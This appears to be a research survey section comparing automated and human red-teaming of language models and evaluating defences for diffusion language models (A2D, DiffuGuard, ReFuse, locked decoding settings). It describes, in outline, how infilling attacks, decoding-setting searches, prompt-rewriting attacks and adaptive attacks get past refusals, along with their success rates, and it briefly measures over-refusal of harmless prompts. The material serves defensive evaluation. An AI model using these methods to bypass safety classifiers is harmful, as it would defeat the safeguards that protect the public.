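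By late 2026, people no longer outperformed automated systems in at least one area. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The targets were classifier guards, separate models that screen for content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that the company met the goal with an automated system on October 6, nearly three months early. The company compared the system with bounties held between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers.

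The Anvil system found more serious jailbreaks than people did in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). It needed no more than 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight test questions, plus weaker ones for three others.

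In a separate test, Anvil searched for ways to make a model leak its private reasoning. It found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. At one request per minute, the experts' requests would have taken 1,700 hours, so they presumably used scripts too. On Crucible, automation succeeded with many more requests than people sent, but here it needed far fewer, so it no longer has to rely on sending more requests.

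At the UK government's AI Security Institute, the same team probes models by hand and with automated search. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team asking a model for dangerous instructions and, after it refused, running a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts until the model complied. According to a job notice from the institute, its misuse team both researches new attack routes and builds automated attack tools.

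Manual probing also takes longer as safeguards improve. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

Companies still seek human ideas. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreak tactics, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to help identify emerging risks. These programmes show where companies expect people to contribute, but not how much those people find.

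### Coverage and new kinds of weakness

A program can test far more cases than people can, but only within limits that someone has set. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much these limits matter. They took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. An attack program followed each of the 45 versions to write 100 prompts, which it refined against five models.

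Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% of the time when they named a narrower type. Across all tests, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The comparison of examples is weaker evidence because whether a version had them depended on which of the five originals it came from, and the originals differ in other ways. The measured properties of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

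Feffer and colleagues conclude that a test's designers decide what it covers, and that a test can't rule out harms it wasn't designed to look for. This applies even more strictly to automated search over decoding settings, which can only try options on an explicit list. TrustLDM-Auto chooses among three lengths and six decoding orders, so it can't show that a fourth length or a high temperature is dangerous. The 2023 search by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues varied sampling settings, so more computation would not have led it to suffix contexts. A search could try those only after someone noticed that diffusion models accept fixed text after a gap and added that option to the list.

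A program has a much larger advantage over people in searching the listed decoding settings than in searching for prompts. People know from experience what persuades, distracts or confuses a reader, and some of this works on language models, but they have no comparable experience with block sizes. They would have had little reason to try the combination of decoding order and context that made Dream fail on nearly every AdvBench question. A person would also need 240 hours to read the answers from a full TrustLDM grid on 50 prompts, at half a minute per answer.

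The contexts are an exception because they are text, so people's skill with words should help. Context also had the largest effect on the rate of harmful outputs. An evaluator with little human time should therefore use it to write contexts and leave the numerical settings to the program.

Automated methods can also search for varied weaknesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a search with explicit diversity and coverage requirements, and reports that this approach kept finding new vulnerabilities after other methods had levelled off. Without such requirements, a search over decoding settings might return the same weakness several times. For example, it might do so under the highest-confidence and largest-margin orders, which gave nearly the same harmful rates on LLaDA. However, a coverage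 requirement still needs a list of categories.

People may not always have to write these lists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

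Benchmarks already existed for all ten problems, so the study doesn't show that agents can recognise a kind of failure that nobody has described. Listing a decoder's adjustable settings is easier, and an agent that can read the source code could probably do it about as well as an engineer.

### Repeating a result

Anyone with the code, the model and the random seeds can rerun an automated search, at least approximately, but a contest can't be repeated with the same people because they have already learned what works. A negative result from a search is also more informative, because the log records exactly which configurations the program tried on which prompts. When a group of people finds nothing, readers have to guess how hard they looked.

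A single run of a search can still mislead, so Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) recommend a series of runs in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*. When a human tester records the prompt, every decoding setting and the seed, others can test that case as often as they like. This makes the finding fully checkable, even though the search that led to it is not. Testers who work through a chat window often can't record the settings, because the service may not show them.

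### Deciding whether a finding matters

A program can check success on Crucible without error because a user either obtains the secret or doesn't, but there is no such test for harm. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises teams to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, and to score the request separately from the response. It also recommends that specialists judge whether the model's output is dangerous, because the same code can protect a network or break into one.

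Decoding settings make it harder to judge whether an answer is harmful. An answer written at high temperature, or with many tokens per step, may look like complete instructions but contain errors that make it useless. A judge model may flag it because it has the right form and vocabulary. Only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the instructions would work.

People also have to work out who could exploit the weakness. Anyone who downloads an open model can change all its settings, so every configuration matters. If a company offers a model only through a service that fixes the decoding order, a failure under another order doesn't affect its customers, though it may matter if the company later changes its decoder. A search ranks both cases equally unless someone specifies which settings users can change.

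### The people who do the work

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation should support the people who do red teaming. They describe a workforce of employed specialists, contractors from outsourcing firms, crowdworkers paid by the task and unpaid volunteers. Employers, by contrast, often justify automation as a way to save money, test more systems or spare workers from distressing text.

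Zhang and colleagues draw their main evidence from the history of content moderation, the removal of harmful posts online. Social media companies also automated that work to cut costs. Users complained that the software flagged harmless posts, which could leave moderators with more to review. They suggest that the companies' early automation increased the pressure on moderators to work quickly without giving them more support. Many moderators left their jobs, and some sued.

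Zhang and colleagues propose three aims for automation:

- *Proficiency* means that tools should build workers' skills, for example by letting new staff practise on material of gradually increasing severity, or by generating variations of a prompt that an expert has written.
- *Agency* means that workers should keep control over the decisions that need their judgement, while software handles the obvious cases.
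- *Adaptability* means that people should stay involved where harm depends on local context. Automated moderation, for instance, failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

Zhang and colleagues base their argument on an analogy and on earlier research with moderators, so it doesn't show that mixed teams find more weaknesses. Anvil's results suggest that they may not do so on well-defined technical targets. Zhang and colleagues accept that automation is valuable for finding some technical vulnerabilities, and their argument is strongest for misinformation, bias and other harms that depend on social context.

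Their warning about workload also applies to searches over decoding settings. People who probe a well-trained model by hand read mostly refusals, while those who check a search's results read the answers a judge picked out as most harmful. Automation therefore removes much of the tedious work but makes the remaining work more distressing. Feffer and colleagues automated both the attacks and the judging, but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output. Much of this reading may also be wasted, because many flagged answers are false alarms.

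### One way to share the work

An evaluator testing an open diffusion model could combine the strengths of people and programs as follows. The numbers are only an example.

1. People define the space. Because the model is open, they allow every setting that a user could change. They choose 50 harmful prompts, write down what will count as harmful, and list four decoding orders, three lengths, two rates of decoding (one or four tokens per step) and three contexts. This makes 72 configurations.
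2. The search ranks the configurations. It tests each one on 10 prompts, then tests the best four for each context on the remaining 40. This takes 1,200 answers instead of 3,600, and the limit of four per context keeps a single dangerous context from filling the whole list.
3. People check the top cases. They read 40 answers from each of the four highest-ranked configurations and 40 from the default settings, including some that the judge passed as harmless. At one minute each, 200 answers take one reader 3 hours and 20 minutes. A specialist sees only those that look complete and dangerous.
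4. People extend the space, using what they noticed while reading, and the search starts again.

Suppose the readers find that the top configuration is a false alarm because its answers just repeat the fixed text. The second is a real weakness, the third is the same weakness at another length, and the fourth produces broken text. They also notice that many harmful answers in the second configuration open with a refusal and switch to complying exactly where a new block begins. The search could not have tested whether block size matters, because block size was not on its list of settings. The team therefore runs a second round of only 36 configurations, combining three block sizes with the four orders and three lengths while keeping the second configuration's context and decoding rate.

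If the judge fails to recognise a configuration's harmful answers, that configuration will rank near the bottom. The readers should therefore also check a few answers from low-ranked configurations chosen at random.

The team can limit distress by rotating the reading among several people, letting them stop as soon as a label is clear, and setting a daily maximum. It should not eliminate the human check, because in this example the check changed the verdict on two of the top four configurations and led to the idea for the next round.

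An AI agent could take over parts of the first and fourth steps, such as listing the decoder's settings or suggesting new contexts. People would still decide which users the test should protect, what counts as harm and when to stop. They could reasonably stop after two rounds in a row without a new kind of confirmed weakness. Feffer and colleagues ask red-teamers to disclose their instructions along with their results. Evaluators of decoding settings should also disclose the configurations they tested, so that readers can see which settings they left out.

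## Defences that hold across settings

Blocking one dangerous configuration does little good if another works almost as well, so developers need defences that also work under settings they did not anticipate. They can retrain the model, change the decoder, screen requests before decoding starts, or stop users from changing the settings. Infilling attacks place fixed text around gaps in the answer. On LLaDA, one kind of retraining cut their success rate from about 80% to about 1% under five decoding orders. But researchers have tested each defence on only a small part of the possible settings.

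### Training a model to refuse at any position

Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first decoding steps. Jeung and colleagues designed A2D ("any-order, any-step defense") to make a diffusion model refuse at later steps too. A2D trains the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position of a harmful answer, wherever the masks are and however much text surrounds them.

The team started from models that already had safety training and used 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. Each training step runs as follows:

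1. The program draws a prompt x with an answer y. The answer is either unsafe or safe, and the safe ones include refusals of harmful prompts.
2. It draws a number t evenly between 0 and 1 and sets the masking rate λ = (1 − ε)t + ε, where ε is a small minimum.
3. It masks each token of the answer independently with probability λ.
4. If the answer is unsafe, the target y*_i at every masked position i is the end-of-text token. If the answer is safe, the target is the original token.
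5. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over the set M of masked positions:

Loss = −Σ_{i in M} log q(y*_i | x, visible tokens)

With λ = 0.3, the model receives about 70% of a harmful answer, as in an infilling attack, and learns to leave the gaps empty. With λ = 0.95, it receives little besides the prompt, as at the start of normal decoding. The program picks the masked positions at random, so the training favours no decoding order.

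Jeung and colleagues also tried other refusal tokens, such as "the" and a symbol the model had never seen. These gave similar protection but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63% to between 55% and 61%. The end-of-text token probably lowers scores less because models already often produce it as padding.

The next table shows LLaDA's harmful rates before and after A2D training. PAIR and ReNeLLM are the attacks that rewrite the prompt.

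| Decoding order | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | ReNeLLM, before | ReNeLLM, after | Infilling, before | Infilling, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 71.3% | 22.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% | 81.3% | 1.3% |
| Right-to-left | 76.9% | 8.8% | 54.4% | 7.5% | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| Highest confidence | 76.3% | 12.5% | 56.3% | 17.5% | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| Lowest entropy | 75.0% | 9.4% | 53.1% | 12.5% | 84.4% | 0.6% |
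| Random | 73.1% | 18.1% | 58.1% | 10.6% | 76.9% | 1.3% |

The protection against infilling holds under all five orders. On Dream, the infilling rate fell from over 80% to zero under each, and on LLaDA 1.5 it fell to between 1.9% and 3.8%.

The results for PAIR are less even. Before the training, decoding order hardly mattered, but afterwards the rate under left-to-right decoding was more than twice the rate under right-to-left. Left-to-right was also the worst order for PAIR on LLaDA 1.5, and it tied for worst on Dream. One possible reason is that right-to-left decoding starts at the end of the answer, where the model produces end-of-text tokens far more readily than at the beginning.

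If that is right, an A2D model might also leave harmless questions unanswered under right-to-left decoding. Jeung and colleagues measured capability only with the highest-confidence order, so their results don't show whether this happens. Under that order, LLaDA lost little capability after A2D training. Its average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general tests and from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics and science, and rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on programming. Its average harmful rate over five kinds of attack fell from 60.2% to 6.8%, compared with 21.6% for the best competing training method.

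The length test used only the PAIR attack on LLaDA 1.5. The harmful rate rose with answer length in the model without A2D, but A2D kept it low at every length. Other kinds of safety training gave erratic results. At 256 tokens, a model trained on ordinary refusals had a higher harmful rate than the model without that training. The main experiments used 512 tokens because that length gave high harmful rates, which made them a harder test than short answers would have been.

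A defence can also make a model refuse too much. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the A2D models answered all of them. But Hazimeh and colleagues found that even undefended LLaDA refuses 12% of such prompts, so the two teams probably counted refusals differently. After A2D training, LLaDA answered 33 of the 70 longest harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a similar benchmark, down from 39. LLaDA 1.5 answered 38, up from 32, and Dream answered 9, down from 10. A2D did at least as well here as the other training methods, but it may still have made LLaDA somewhat more cautious.

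*Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, ICML 2026) reports an attack that succeeds more often against A2D (89.9%) than against the undefended model (76.1%). A2D's low attack success rates under five decoding orders therefore don't guarantee safety when an attacker interferes with decoding in another way. A2D refuses with a single special token, so it also depends on the decoder handling that token normally.

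### Randomness that fades during decoding

DiffuGuard, by Li and colleagues, changes the decoder and leaves the weights alone. The team had found that a random decoding order was slightly safer than highest confidence but produced worse text. DiffuGuard therefore adds randomness in the early steps, which matter most for refusals, and withdraws it later. At step n of N, it gives each candidate token the score

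score_i = (1 − α_n) × p_i + α_n × R_i

and keeps the candidates with the highest scores. Here p_i is the model's confidence in the candidate at position i, and R_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The weight of the randomness shrinks steadily to zero:

α_n = α₀ × (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose a refusal word with 60% confidence competes with a token at 80%. The highest-confidence order always picks the other token first. With α₀ = 0.3, the refusal word has a 14% chance of being picked over the other token at the first step, and that chance falls to zero about 44% of the way through the run.

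A second component, audit and repair, deals with attacks that add text around a request. Before decoding, the program runs the plain request through the model and averages the model's internal representations into a vector h_plain. It does the same for the full input, including the attack's text, at the first decoding step, to get h_full. The difference between them is

SD = 1 − (h_plain · h_full) / (‖h_plain‖ × ‖h_full‖)

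An SD above a threshold means the added text has greatly changed the model's reaction. In that case, after the first block, the decoder masks a random share of that block again, bans the tokens that were there, and fills the gaps in a few extra steps. The decoder does not repair later blocks.

The paper's main result is a fall in the average harmful rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across six kinds of attack. Reaching 14.7% also requires a safety reminder in the prompt, as this table of averages shows.

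| Model | No defence | DiffuGuard | Reminder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.1% | 31.1% | 30.4% | 17.5% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 46.7% | 32.0% | 28.2% | 13.4% |
| Dream | 34.9% | 7.6% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| MMaDA | 62.7% | 40.4% | 39.7% | 18.3% |
| Average | 47.9% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 14.7% |

The randomness helps little against infilling. On LLaDA, it lowered the harmful rate of an infilling attack only from 98.7% to 98.1%, while audit and repair alone lowered it to 51.9%. Against disguised requests, the randomness lowered the rate from 24.0% to 21.0%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by three points.

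Two other teams later tested DiffuGuard and got much weaker results. The table compares the harmful rates for the same type of infilling attack.

| Test | LLaDA, no defence | LLaDA, DiffuGuard | Dream, no defence | Dream, DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 98.7% | 51.9% | 99.2% | 6.9% |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | 97.1% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | 85.5% | 76.5% | 35.8% | 56.7% |

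The prompts and judges differed between the tests, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a drop of 92 points in one and a rise of 21 in another. The audit might explain the gap. It needs the plain request as a separate input, which researchers have because they built the attack themselves. A real service receives only the combined text and would have to identify the request within it.

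Lee and colleagues, who had measured how long risky tokens persist on LLaDA, also built a decoder-based defence. At each step, it estimates from the model's internal state how harmful the answer is becoming and pushes the predictions at masked positions towards refusal, more strongly when the estimate is high. If a small classifier flags the first block, the decoder masks that block and 80% of the prompt, then resumes decoding. On LLaDA, the rate of harmful answers under infilling fell from 85.5% to 63.4%, and on Dream it stayed at about 36%. The main tests used answers of 128 tokens in blocks of 32, so they don't show how well the defence works on longer ones.

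### Latent adversarial training under search

For autoregressive models, Lin and colleagues used their search program, BOA, to test latent adversarial training, a method by Sheshadri and colleagues. It trains a model to behave safely even when its internal activations are disturbed in ways that push it towards harmful answers. BOA found no harmful answers under the model's default settings. With top-k sampling at k = 5, it found them for three of the 128 prompts (2.34%). On the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the same change of settings had raised the share of prompts with harmful answers from 24% to over 90%.

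Lin and colleagues conclude that the defence works along most alternative paths an answer could take. The evidence is narrow because it comes from two configurations and ten minutes of searching per prompt. The 0% may also include timeouts. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, so the result should be read alongside tests on harmless requests.

### Detection before decoding

As a side effect of A2D training, the model gives the end-of-text token a high probability at the first step when a prompt is plainly harmful. Jeung and colleagues used this to stop decoding early whenever the probability at the leftmost position exceeded 0.9. This made refusals six times faster but wrongly stopped 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. They checked only the leftmost position because a short harmless reply also has end-of-text tokens further along.

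In November 2026, Hazimeh and colleagues presented ReFuse, a detector that works on models without special training. It uses two simple classifiers, which they trained on 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. One classifier uses the model's internal representation of the prompt. The other uses its representation of the answer positions while they are all still masked. The detector combines their scores:

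s(x) = w × p_prompt(x) + (1 − w) × p_answer(x)

If s(x) reaches a threshold, the service returns a standard refusal and never starts decoding. The team chose the weight w and the threshold on separate validation data to balance missed attacks against wrongly refused requests.

The two classifiers catch different attacks. On LLaDA, the prompt classifier alone left a harmful rate of 63.4% under infilling but only 1.7% under PAIR. The answer classifier alone left 6.3% under infilling and 30.0% under PAIR. With both, the rates were 8.6% and 0.6%. Averaged over plain harmful requests and eight attacks, ReFuse lowered LLaDA's harmful rate from 63.3% to 3.3%, while refusals of XSTest prompts rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. On Dream, the average fell from 44.3% to 13.2%, but ReNeLLM still succeeded 87.2% of the time.

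When a detector computes its score before the decoder fills any position, the decoding order, temperature and number of steps can't change that score. They affect only what happens to the harmful requests that the detector misses. Answer length could change the score because it determines how many masked positions the model starts with. Hazimeh and colleagues tested four lengths and two remasking rules without retraining the classifiers. The table shows LLaDA's harmful rates with ReFuse.

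| Attack and decoding order | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling, highest confidence | 0.6% | 4.6% | 8.0% | 15.4% |
| Infilling, random | 1.1% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| ReNeLLM, highest confidence | 7.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| ReNeLLM, random | 7.8% | 12.2% | 14.4% | 12.8% |

As expected, the decoding order makes little difference. But the infilling rate roughly doubles from 256 to 512 tokens, while the undefended model fails over 90% of the time at every length. Hazimeh and colleagues describe the detector as robust to these changes, which is fair compared with no defence, but the trend suggests it would miss more at 1,024 tokens. They trained the answer classifier on 256 masked positions, so training it on several lengths might help.

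### Fixing the settings

A company that runs its own model can stop customers from changing the decoding settings, and by late 2026 several had done so on at least some models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that requests supplying the start of the answer will return an error.

OpenAI's newest models have similar limits. The reseller APIYI found that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests that set a temperature. The older GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

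EvoLink (2026), a company that resells access to models, reported in July that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept sampling settings but ignore them, and that Google rejects requests that end with a partly written answer. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets a temperature for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the rules differ between models. The Chinese company Moonshot lists temperature and top-p as unchangeable in its documentation for Kimi K2.6.

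Evaluators can draw the wrong conclusions when a service silently ignores settings. EvoLink found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, still listed temperature and top-p as supported for the two Gemini models. An evaluator who compared five temperatures through it would see no difference and might conclude that temperature doesn't affect safety. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that a successful request doesn't prove that an application still behaves as its settings intended. Before testing safety, an evaluator should check that an extreme value visibly changes answers to harmless prompts.

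Fixed settings let the developer test exactly the configuration that customers use. In BOA's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a ban on pure top-k sampling would have removed the most dangerous configurations. But customers can still ask the same question many times, and BOA also found harmful answers under that model's default settings. Customers may also keep some control over decoding. Those using Claude Fable 5.2 can choose among five effort levels and can usually require a set answer format, so a search could still vary both.

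A provider's limits on decoding settings don't protect a model whose weights are public, because whoever downloads it also chooses the decoder. For example, Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so the limits on its own service don't apply to people who run those models themselves. These users can also leave out DiffuGuard or ReFuse, which are separate software. The effects of A2D and latent adversarial training stay in the weights, at least until someone retrains the model.

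The provider of an infilling service can fix the temperature and the decoding order, but it can't stop customers from supplying text on both sides of a gap, because that is what they pay for. In the test of Mercury Edit 2, this context was enough to produce high rates of harmful output. The provider can still screen the context and the completed text together, or run a detector like ReFuse on its own servers. It would have to test the detector on ordinary editing work, because a document about crime or medicine may contain alarming passages for good reasons.

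### What a defence paper should report

A defence paper should list every configuration it tested and give the worst result as well as the average. The published results for LLaDA show how much worse the worst result can be than the average or the result under the default configuration, which is the one each paper used for its main results.

| Defence and attack | Configurations | Default | Average | Worst |
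|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2D, infilling | 5 orders | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| A2D, PAIR | 5 orders | 12.5% | 14.3% | 22.5% |
| ReFuse, infilling | 4 lengths, 2 orders | 8.6% | 7.3% | 16.6% |
| ReFuse, ReNeLLM | 4 lengths, 2 orders | 14.4% | 11.7% | 15.0% |

In two of the four rows, the worst rate is nearly twice the default, though the researchers should confirm it on new prompts.

Teams need to search again for the worst configuration after adding a defence. On undefended LLaDA, the PAIR attack succeeded most often under right-to-left decoding, at 76.9%. After A2D training, right-to-left became the safest of the five decoding orders. A team that retested only that order would have reported a success rate of 8.8% and missed the 22.5% under left-to-right decoding. Teams also need to test each configuration on harmless requests.

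Finally, the paper should state whether the attackers could adapt to the defence and what they had access to. Hazimeh and colleagues tested an adaptive attack by giving PAIR the detector's score after each attempt. With up to nine rounds of rewriting, it got a harmful answer for 11.1% of the goals, compared with 0.6% for ordinary PAIR, and the success rate grew with the number of rounds. They did not test attackers who compute the classifiers' gradients, which anyone could do with an open model and a published detector.

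An adaptive attacker would search the settings again with the defence in place. For example, researchers could run TrustLDM-Auto against an A2D model, using the search's usual lengths, decoding orders and freshly written contexts. The infilling attacks in the A2D paper did not use that search, so their near-zero success rates do not show whether it would succeed.
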